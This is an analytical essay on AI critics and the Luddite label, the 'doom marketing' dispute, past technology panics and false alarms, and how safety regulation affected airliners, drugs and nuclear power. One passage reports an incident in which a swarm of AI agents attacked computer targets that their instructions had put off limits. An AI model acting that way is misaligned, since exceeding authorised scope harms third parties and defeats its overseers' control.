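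Winner's proposal is easily confused with smashing machines. In *The Luddites are Back*, Bauerlein (1996) lists him with Glendinning and Mander, in an article that opens with Kirkpatrick Sale taking a sledgehammer to a computer on stage, though she adds that one label hardly covers such different people. Merchant's "Luddite Tribunals" fall somewhere between Sale and Winner. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Merchant told Hayes that a panel debates whether a device harms or benefits society, and someone takes a hammer to it if the vote goes against it. The panel easily decided against a Ring doorbell camera. A laptop was harder to judge because the panel had to weigh its use to journalists against the labour conditions in the factories that supply its parts. The debate sounds useful, but nobody tries living without the laptop before the vote.

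### A complaint that no test can answer

Satisfying Merchant's complaint does little to satisfy the demand for reliability, and vice versa. Merchant would still object to an error-free translation program if an agency used it to halve its translators' pay, even though the program would meet any reliability requirement. If the translators owned the agency and all voted for a program that nobody had tested on medical leaflets, most of Merchant's complaint would disappear, but a patient who read the wrong dose would be no safer.

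Demands for reliable AI and the grievances of self-described Luddites overlap in places. Merchant complained to Bateman that generative AI is teaching customers to put up with a product that is wrong 10% of the time, and asked whether even 96% accuracy would be good enough for most tasks. The knitters had the same grievance about shoddy stockings. But a more accurate system would settle only the grievance about quality, and would probably worsen the grievance about jobs.

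Merchant's position also differs from Glendinning's manifesto, which called for dismantling computers regardless of who owned them, but he has recently moved a little closer to hers. In *On Refusing AI*, he describes a new mode of protest in which people no longer ask whether a given AI product is good or bad, but whether they want AI "to exist in this space at all". If the space is a classroom, this refusal is still much narrower than Glendinning's, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only ownership is at fault.

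Williams (2026) makes a similar complaint about the sciences in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, which tries to explain to scientists and engineers why some of them "may be feeling a bit Luddite". Between about 1600 and 1800, English landowners enclosed common land as private property, and villagers lost the right to graze animals and gather firewood there. Williams treats the scientific literature as a commons too, built and maintained by researchers largely outside the market. AI companies train their models on it along with the rest of the internet. The companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the people who wrote the material can so far expect a total in the low billions, most of it from a single $1.5 billion settlement over books.

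Williams acknowledges that a paper remains available after a company trains on it, unlike a fenced field, which villagers can no longer use, but thinks AI can harm the commons in another way, by flooding it with machine-written "slop" that undermines the social systems, such as peer review, that sustain it. This claim could be checked, for instance by counting submissions and the hours reviewers spend on them. The complaint about unpaid authors is a claim about fairness, and Williams insists that a court ruling would not settle it, since something legal may still be unjust. Williams also says it is no longer tenable to call AI all smoke and mirrors. The argument does not depend on AI failing, since companies gain more from the commons as their models become more useful.

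Other critics of the industry think hostility to "AI" is a mistake. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, point out that the word covers things from single computational methods to imaginary superintelligences, and that posters at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. They argue that anyone who curses "AI" as one thing with a will of its own has accepted the picture companies use to sell it. Like Andreessen, they call the result a moral panic, but they largely blame the companies for it and want them held to account.

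Luccioni and LaCroix also conclude that if "AI" names no unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern it must fail. This goes too far, because "drug" covers both aspirin and heroin, and legislators regulate drugs by saying which ones they mean. Luccioni and LaCroix's point does count against slogans that don't specify a technology, since someone who wants AI out of the classroom has to say whether a spelling checker may stay.

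### Extinction as advertising

Many self-described Luddites have little patience with people who fear that AI will kill everyone. Merchant gave his reasons in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "a little bit scared" of his own technology. He argued that such public statements are good marketing because they tempt people to try the product and persuade companies that they must buy it before their rivals do. A firm that was truly worried, he wrote, would not attach its product to a search engine. He added that talk of an all-powerful machine obscures more immediate problems, such as biased results and the copying of artists' work, and cited the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker in support.

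The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) told worried readers that AI would not exterminate them and that they should worry about the companies instead. He repeated the charge of "doom marketing", also made by Luccioni and LaCroix, that announcing a technology can destroy civilisation promotes it as powerful and therefore valuable.

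Coxon had anticipated this. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a statement that Solnit (2026) quotes at length in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*. According to him, many executives and senior researchers voice their fears in private and tone them down for the press, the opposite of what an advertiser would do. Merchant himself reports that researchers still working at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed Coxon, and that two more AI employees quit. A month later, Pariser (2026) described a Berkeley gathering of AI researchers, executives and activists in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* as sunny on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. This is good evidence that many of the people expressing fear are sincere, though it doesn't show that the fear is justified.

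*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the warnings are simply advertising. After Coxon resigned, many Twitter accounts began to describe AI safety as a "psyop", perhaps run on behalf of Big Tech. Johnston says industry insiders and political groups were spreading this story because they want AI left unregulated. If so, part of the industry evidently thinks the warnings are bad for business. He grants that well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism.

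An executive can be frightened of AI and also notice that the fear impresses investors. Merchant makes a good case that companies have profited from talk of doom, but it would be a genetic fallacy to infer that the talk is therefore false. He separately argues that AI systems have done harm only because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". Yet he told Hayes that nobody can ever fully control a large language model, and that such models sometimes behave in ways their programmers did not expect. Safety researchers start from this problem and would ask what happens when a much more capable system has the same defect. Merchant's argument that people direct AI systems does not help much if their attempts to direct them fail.

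In *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026), Merchant also asks why companies keep building something they believe could kill everyone. The question is fair, but insincerity is only one possible answer. Coxon's answer was that they are "racing" to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". A Luddite could have made the same complaint about a few firms taking a decision that affects everybody.

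The charge of distraction has weakened as well. In 2023 Merchant thought fear of a rogue AI drew attention away from ordinary harms. By 2026 he thought this fear might help strengthen the movement against the big technology companies, including the protests against data centres, partly because the public now knew more about the ordinary harms. He still told Hayes that people in AI safety do not really share his concerns. But he noted that they keep proposing transparency and outside checks, and that the companies resist both for fear of revealing how much they control what their models say, which he presumably wants revealed too.

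### Whether the name can be reclaimed

Merchant and Sadowski are right that the Luddites were not ignorant of machines, but less convincing when they say the Luddites had nothing against new ones. Merchant himself writes that when Edmund Cartwright asked weavers to comment on his power loom, they refused to touch it because they could see it would automate their work. People had also smashed James Hargreaves's spinning jennies before the Luddites existed. Goedecke observes in *Blood in the datacenter* that AI's opponents are adopting the name Luddite, and elsewhere he complains that sympathetic books play down how violent and conservative the movement was. He also calls it "a little bit fascist", which poorly describes men who could not vote or legally form a union. But he is right about the violence, and the knitters who broke frames because women worked them were not progressive.

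Friendlier critics doubt that the Luddites are a good model. Snow (2026), in *We Can Do Better than Luddism*, admires their stand but points out that they lost, and looks instead to how shipwrights organised in the same century. Merchant answers this kind of objection by saying that soldiers and hangings defeated the Luddites, not the merits of the factory. That is a fair defence of their cause, but it is less useful to someone choosing tactics, because modern states can also use force. A newsletter from Discourse Magazine warns that writers in search of a "usable past" tend to rely on it too heavily.

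Even if historians accepted everything Merchant says, most people would go on using the word as they do now. In a passage from his book quoted in Karpf's *we should all be luddites now*, Merchant writes that anyone who already knew the word probably knew it as an insult, for someone "doomed and at least a little dumb". In May 2026 Senator Chris Murphy told graduating students to resist the technology industry's obsession with efficiency, and then, Salon reported, assured them "I'm not a Luddite." An essay on the Rochester Institute of Technology's website recalls opening talks with the same disclaimer because it "puts people at ease". Merchant told Hayes that even union leaders are timid about looking like Luddites. Insults can become ordinary names, as "Quaker" and "Tory" did, but these speakers evidently do not think "Luddite" has become one yet.

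For a safety advocate, reclaiming the word is a weak defence. A critic who calls Coxon a Luddite means that he is afraid of technology, which he spent three years building. Showing that the Luddites had good reasons does not answer that charge. Accepting the name in Merchant's sense would also commit Coxon to views about ownership and wages that he may not hold. It might associate him with sabotage, since Merchant speaks warmly of people who destroy Flock cameras, which read car number plates for the police.

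Merchant and Sadowski call themselves Luddites and take the name as a compliment. Their critics have to argue about who should own AI and who should share in what it earns, and those questions would remain even if AI systems scored perfectly on tests.

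## What past warnings about technology show

Andreessen bases his charge of technophobia on a history of exaggerated panics about new technology. If he is right about that history, someone who cannot follow the technical arguments about AI still has a reason to discount the warnings, much as an insurer can price a new driver's policy from the accidents of other drivers the same age. Whether this reasoning works for AI depends on how often past warnings were wrong and whether AI is comparable to the technologies that earlier generations feared.

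### Technopanics

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at George Mason University, set out the theory behind this argument in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defines a technopanic as an intense response by the public, politicians and academics to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. His examples include dime novels (cheap nineteenth-century fiction), comic books, films, music and video games.

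Thierer's main example is the campaign against violent video games. Campaigners argued that these games make children violent, so adults should keep children away from them. He answers that researchers still dispute whether the link exists, and that a violent child's family and state of mind may explain more than the games do. Most children play without coming to harm. Even if the games harm a few, parents can screen what their children play, so that harm would not justify a ban. He also cites figures showing that murder, rape and robbery by young people had fallen.

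Thierer argues that panics grow through "threat inflation", a term from foreign policy studies for making a threat seem larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would justify. He blames nostalgia, older people's unease about the young, a press that sells bad news, companies that want to hold back their rivals, and what he calls "soft Ludditism". ITIF describes a similar cycle in privacy fears, which rise soon after a product appears and fade once people are used to it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, agrees with Thierer that the instinct to legislate usually goes further than is justified.

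Alarm about a technology can fade because it seems unfounded in hindsight or because somebody dealt with the danger. Few people now think that comic books ruined a generation, but people stopped worrying about exploding steam boilers partly because engineers and inspectors made boilers safer.

People can respond intensely to a real danger, so meeting Thierer's definition of a technopanic also doesn't establish that the alarm is mistaken. Threat inflation does imply a mistake, but showing it requires a disinterested analysis of the danger, and a critic who has that analysis hardly needs the history. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) called 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI and documented the most extreme rhetoric, which shows that people are alarmed but not that the danger is small.

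A warning that looks wrong after ten years may only have been early, and one of Thierer's own examples is less convincing now for that reason. In 2013 he treated talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor", a catastrophic cyberattack, as threat inflation. No such attack has happened, but Castro, who shares ITIF's dislike of alarm, now wants an urgent national effort to defend against AI models that exploit software flaws.

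### Failed prophecies

Other critics compare AI "doomers", a dismissive word for people who think AI may cause a catastrophe, with earlier prophets of disaster. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that studies security, argues that the alarm about AI follows a string of earlier scares, all of them mistaken. It cites a magazine's 1964 announcement that an age of famine had begun and early-1970s claims that the earth, which now has 8 billion people, could not sustain 4 billion.

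The think tank's list of people who were wrong also includes a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. The think tank counts 7 million Covid-19 deaths over three years, while the World Health Organization has estimated nearly 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit is a strange choice for the list because, by either figure, a deadly pandemic began a few months after the warning.

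Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich predicted mass famine, but the population doubled while agricultural efficiency tripled. Yudkowsky said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will reach kindergarten in about 2028, and their survival would prove little, because he said they had a fair chance of surviving.

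The same difficulty affects a longer list by the political scientist John Mueller. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) sets the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade beside a century of failed predictions about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of life was near and "cannot be evaded". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

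These men were sure, and one failure is enough to refute a sure prediction. A warning that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening is much harder to discredit. If ten people each warned of an unrelated disaster, and each disaster really had a 10% chance, there would be a 35% chance that none of them happened. It would take 29 such warnings for that chance to drop below 5%. Mueller's list is therefore good evidence against anyone who says AI will certainly kill everyone, but weak evidence against someone who says it might.

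A list of past warnings could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about dangers that people have only recently become able to create, though this does not make extinction more likely.

Some writers connect these failures to the Luddites. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, calls the present alarm a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism". Downes, in *How More Regulation for U.S. Tech Could Backfire*, begins his history of hostility to innovation with the Luddites, whom he wrongly dates to the eighteenth century, and then turns to Thierer's "techno-panic template".

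### Cochrane on jobs and Lind on law

The economist John Cochrane uses the record more carefully than most, because he applies it mainly to warnings about job losses. In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates and other economists and AI researchers signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now*, which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Cochrane replied on *AI*, a podcast from the libertarian Cato Institute. He says that printing did not leave the monks idle and tractors did not leave farmers permanently unemployed, because new machines made goods cheaper, people bought more, and unforeseen trades appeared. He thinks governments should wait and respond to job losses if they occur.

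The sceptics' strongest evidence in this record is that people have predicted lasting mass unemployment from machines many times, in similar cases, and have been wrong each time. Cochrane admits that there is "always a possibility" of a different outcome, and that skilled English weavers lost wages to the automated looms even though textile jobs as a whole increased. Some of the machine-breakers' contemporaries were therefore right about what the machines would do to them, though an economist who looked only at total employment would have called their warning a false alarm.

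He is less convincing when he moves beyond jobs. He lists overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear power and "the climate catastrophe" as scares that recur every five years or so. Later he says that vague fears shut off nuclear power for a generation, "and that's why we have a climate problem". If there is a climate problem, the warnings about it were not simply false alarms. His model for handling danger is aviation, where people found problems along the way and fixed them. That works well when an accident destroys one aeroplane and investigators can study the wreckage, but it is poor advice for an accident that nobody survives.

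*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) is less about past panics than its title suggests. Lind thinks existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. His most important reason is that "there is no 'one' AI", only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. If so, no single verdict can cover all warnings about AI. Past mistaken fears about films might be relevant to chatbots, but they would have very little bearing on software that helps to launch missiles.

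### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The critics mostly choose examples that suit them. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who study environmental and health risks, checked those examples. They first published the results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), then expanded the paper into *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. An earlier volume of that report had covered only warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

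Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then checked each case against the conclusions of international scientific bodies, or of national agencies and journals where there was no international review. They counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected danger did not exist.

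| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists do not yet know | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critic considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

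The reported figure of four in 88 is correct, but it does not mean that only 5% of warnings are false, because critics of regulation picked the 88 cases for looking like false alarms rather than sampling warnings at random. Even so, nearly a third of the cases turned out to be real dangers.

The definition also lowers the count of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner exclude the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because no government restricted the vaccine, yet the claim was a false alarm in the ordinary sense and persuaded parents in Britain to leave their children unvaccinated. Excluding it makes sense in a study of regulation, but the premise about technopanics concerns warnings, whether or not a law followed. If all 11 alarms that regulators ignored were false, the total would be 15. If all 32 undecided cases also proved harmless, it would be 47, or 53%. The true share of false alarms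 on this list could be anywhere between one in twenty and about half, depending mostly on how one counts the undecided cases.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that even the 28 real dangers were too many. He objected that the study called highly uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, for example because scientists knew of no safe level of exposure, or because a study had found a correlation that might not be causal. He has a point, since the list includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner should demand the same high confidence before calling an alarm true that they demand before calling one false. Still, Cox's objection does little to support the critics' claims that the alarms about acid rain, radon, or second-hand smoke and lung cancer were false.

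Hansen and Tickner plainly favour precaution. They conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments missed, although they counted only the false alarms. They also suggest that some companies and think tanks complain of over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. But they admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they printed the whole list so that anyone can do so.

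False alarms can also do great damage. The Hoover Institution gives the example of Peru, where officials in a budget crisis cited a possible cancer risk from chlorine as a reason to stop chlorinating much of the country's water. Cholera later broke out. Hansen and Tickner classify this case as undecided. If the warning did contribute to the epidemic, concern about a small, speculative risk helped lead officials to neglect a large, familiar one.

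### What could have told a true alarm from a false one

Two of the four false alarms on the list, the fear that a maize disease would return and the American swine flu scare of 1976, were not about technology. The flu scare is still worth comparing with the ozone layer warning, because in both cases experts asked governments to act before the harm had arrived.

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because the gases were cheap, stable and not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet seen any damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a steep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments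 signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs. They agreed on a full phase-out in 1990, after measurements from aircraft had tied the loss to chlorine. The United Nations estimated that acting from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to a 2013 presentation for the Collaborative on Health and the Environment.

The flu scare began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain that resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it". The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the injection before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

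People at the time could have compared the evidence behind the two warnings. Molina and Rowland described a chemical process, and other scientists could look for each stage of it in a laboratory or in the air. The flu forecast came mainly from patterns in dates. One theory held that epidemics arrive every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, though the next date in that series is 1979. A better reason was that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, but the experts did not know why.

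Another clue was how the evidence changed as scientists collected more of it. The case against CFCs grew stronger, while the case for a deadly flu weakened within months. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. An American study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. The British sample was very small, but the programme's scientists knew of the result and carried on.

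The harm from waiting also differed. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so every year of delay added to damage that nobody could quickly undo. With the flu, one member of the government's advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee hardly discussed this option. It could have meant vaccinating many people too late, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the mass outbreaks began.

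Even so, Ford's decision was defensible. The pandemic of 1968 had cost the country about $3.9 billion. Leaving aside the vaccine's side effects, a $135 million programme that prevented a repeat was worth the money if the chance of one was above roughly 3.5%. A warning can be wrong and still have been worth acting on, so a count of failed warnings is poor evidence of how often people were unreasonable to heed them.

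These clues don't always work, either. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Years of further research established that the process that causes the cancer in rats probably doesn't occur in people. Fortunately, a label is a mild measure, and anyone who still wanted saccharin could buy it.

Warnings are hardest to judge when people acted on them and nothing happened. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed. The Critic's *AI* says that countries that spent millions on repairs fared little better than those that spent nothing. This comparison is the right way to tell an averted disaster from an imaginary one, but it isn't conclusive, because countries that spent nothing may have benefited from repairs that software companies made for all their customers.

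### What to compare AI with

Thierer's examples are mostly media, while Hansen and Tickner's are mostly chemicals, foods and medicines. Someone who reads only Thierer will conclude that warnings are nearly always silly, while a reader of only the European Environment Agency will conclude that governments nearly always act too late. Predicting how AI will turn out requires choosing a reference class, meaning the group of past cases to compare it with.

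"Technology" is a poor group to compare AI with because it covers things with almost nothing in common. Spectacles, insulin pumps, computer viruses and nerve gas are all technologies. People who list technology's successes tend to leave out weapons, many of which governments restrict with almost everybody's approval. The average record of a group this varied is little help in predicting what a new member will do. AI also fits several narrower groups at once. A chatbot is a medium, like comic books, but an AI system that can attack computer networks is in some respects a weapon.

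A defender of technology can reply that "technology is good" is a rule of thumb that may have exceptions. Most medicines that doctors prescribe do more good than harm, so it is sensible to take one without reading the trials, but it is also sensible to stop if the manufacturer's own chemists report that it is dangerous. On this view, the good record of technology puts the burden of proof on people who say AI is different, but they can meet it. The defender can add that nobody has yet built an AI far more capable than people in every respect, so the narrow group to which it would belong has no members. The broad group of all technologies, which has thousands, may therefore be a better guide than speculation.

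This reply is right about the burden of proof, and it rules out any argument that AI must be safe because past inventions were. It is weaker on the empty group. In 1974 scientists had no list of earlier gases that had damaged the ozone layer, so they examined how CFCs behave. Researchers can likewise examine how AI systems behave. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) describes an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer targets that their instructions had put off limits. One incident does not show that AI will kill anyone, but it is more informative about AI than the history of comic books.

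Honigsbaum suggests a narrower comparison, with "gain-of-function" experiments, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. As with AI, the same work promises cures and risks disaster, and some of the alarm comes from specialists. This seems a better comparison than technology in general, though it rests on few cases and Honigsbaum himself asks whether the prophecies are overblown.

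Roger Bate supplied two of Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, he recalls that people once feared railways would cause mental breakdowns and bicycles would make women infertile. Before Covid he expected AI to follow the same pattern, but he now doubts whether modern institutions can be trusted to manage uncertainty without amplifying it.

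### A good record and a 10% risk

Someone can believe that technology usually turns out well and that AI probably will too, and still think a 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high, because the acceptable risk depends on how bad the outcome would be.

Suppose a new technology will bring a gain of 100 if it turns out well. A short test would catch 80% of the dangerous versions, but the delay would take 5 off the result. A long pause would catch all of them, but the delay would take off 40. Neither rejects safe versions, and a dangerous version that is caught brings no harm and no gain. The table gives the average result of each choice for three risks.

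| Choice | 10% chance of losing 50 | 10% chance of losing 2,000 | 1% chance of losing 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 85 | −110 | 79 |
| Short test | 84 | 45 | 90 |
| Long pause | 50 | 50 | 59 |

In the first two columns, the technology has a 90% chance of turning out well. When the possible loss is 50, perhaps because the owner can withdraw the product as soon as something goes wrong, the best choice is to release it at once and fix problems as they appear, as Cochrane recommends. When the possible loss is 2,000 and irreversible, releasing at once is the worst choice, and a long pause is slightly better than a test.

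The last column shows what happens if Ehrlich's failure and Mueller's list persuade a reader to cut the risk from 10% to 1%. The long pause becomes worse than immediate release, and the short test becomes the best choice. These numbers are invented, and a more burdensome test or a less burdensome pause would change the order. But as a rule, a poor record of past warnings counts most against the most burdensome demands, and a test that imposes little burden can be justified even to a very sceptical reader.

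The size of the risk is much less certain than the table implies. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* examined an early claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance of extinction, and found that only 3% of the 4,271 experts contacted had answered the question. Honigsbaum reports expert estimates ranging from 1% to 50%. The record of failed prophecies is a reason to favour the low end of such a range, particularly when the forecaster offers no mechanism that anyone can check.

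Past false alarms about technology justify more doubt about some AI warnings than others. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The history gives good reason to doubt predictions of permanent mass unemployment, which have failed repeatedly in similar circumstances, and to distrust anyone who is certain that the world will end. It has almost no bearing on safety questions such as whether a particular program misreads scans, which a hospital can answer by testing the program.

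## Whether safety requirements hold technology back

Atkinson's main complaint about Musk and Hawking was that their warnings would slow AI down. Industries that have worked under safety rules for years provide better evidence on this than the record of mistaken warnings does, because a mistaken warning may lead to no rule, and even a rule based on a mistake may do little to slow a technology. The results have been very different for airliners, medicines, nuclear power and driverless cars.

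### Airliners

Commercial aviation is the best example for supporters of strict rules. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

Flying became much safer under this regime. Arnold Barnett, who studies airline safety at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The number of passengers grew from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the 1968–1977 risk, 2019's traffic would have meant nearly 13,000 deaths that year, and it is hard to believe that so many people would have kept flying.

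Certification was only one reason flying became safer. Engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes. But air travel grew under a very strict standard, so such a standard doesn't necessarily stop a technology from spreading.

The standard works partly because manufacturers can meet it. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours through trials alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole system. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Boeing's 737 MAX lacked this protection because its flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the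 model for 20 months. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing, and a stricter check might have prevented the grounding.

American makers of small private planes fared worse, shipping nearly 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. The industry mainly blamed lawsuits, but it also complained about the cost of certification, and the FAA simplified its rules for small planes in 2017.

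### New medicines after thalidomide

Before 1962, a company had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. When the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, FDA official Frances Oldham Kelsey distrusted its safety data and asked for more, as Global Health NOW recounts. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application.

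Kelsey obstructed a new product in the plainest sense of the word, and she was right to do so. The Cato Institute points out that nobody, Merrell included, knew of the link with birth defects when the company applied. This makes Kelsey's decision look luckier, but it also illustrates what a delay can achieve, which is to give unforeseen harm time to come to light. (It came to light because other countries had already allowed the drug, and their children suffered for it.)

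Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove a drug effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over trials in people, and removed its deadline. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted the drugs based on a chemical that nobody had sold before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the US market from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

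Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by building a statistical model from 1948 to 1962 data. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than were actually introduced, and he attributed the entire difference to the law. He also found that few of the drugs introduced before 1962 were ineffective, so the law was not mainly keeping out useless products. He put its net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on medicines. This figure leaves out any harm the law prevented by making drugs safer, which he examined in a longer study.

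This method is weak because it attributes to the law everything the model can't explain. Five years later, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* listed other possible causes. Chemists might already have made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies, who might have become more cautious even without a new law. Advances in toxicology had also made thorough testing more expensive.

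Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies had the same science and the same scare but did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the American law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Using more careful methods, they estimated that it multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise. They expected these figures to be too low because Britain had also tightened its safety checks in 1963. So Peltzman was right that the law slowed drug development considerably, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

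Part of the burden was delay. Grabowski and colleagues report that the average drug approval took 7 months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. There is also reason to expect an agency without a deadline to be too slow, because an official who approves a harmful drug can expect a scandal, while nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. According to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025. It met its target date for 44 of them and approved 32 before any other country did. It also sent rejection letters for 18 new drugs.

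The FDA is describing its own performance here, and the target dates don't cover the years a company spends on trials. The 46 drugs also don't show that research is as productive as it was in the 1950s, because twelve are biologics (medicines made from living cells or their products), which the older figures mostly exclude, and companies now spend far more on research. But the FDA still requires proof that a drug works, and it now gives most of its answers on time, so the long waits of the late 1960s were evidently not an inevitable result of that standard.

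*Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent economic analysis, supports this. It finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Those vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

### Nuclear power's rising costs

Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power, and Andreessen blames its decline on the precautionary principle. Cost is a real problem for nuclear plants in the West. McMahon reported figures from an MIT study in which a plant cost more than $8,000 per kilowatt of capacity there, compared with $3,000 to $4,000 in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates.

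One explanation is that American safety rules multiplied. In an article on carbon taxes and nuclear energy, the Cato Institute describes how new rules in the 1970s and 1980s required more materials and labour. In the worst cases, rules changed during construction and builders had to redo finished work. But some of the rules followed accidents, such as a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The institute concludes that nobody knows whether the extra rules were worth their cost.

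The other main explanation is bad management. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT, 2020) examines 50 years of US data and finds that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, the opposite of what happens with most products. Over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from items outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Changes in safety rules explained only some of the excess, according to an MIT summary.

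These explanations overlap. A builder who has to document every weld for an inspector needs more supervisors, so part of what looks like management cost may be the cost of regulation. But South Korea also has a nuclear regulator, and it builds for half the American price or less. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* attributes the American increase to policy choices, since several other countries avoided it. Incentives matter too, because a contractor who earns more when a job runs late has less reason to finish on time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* examines them by estimating how much of an overrun each party causes and how much of the extra money each receives.

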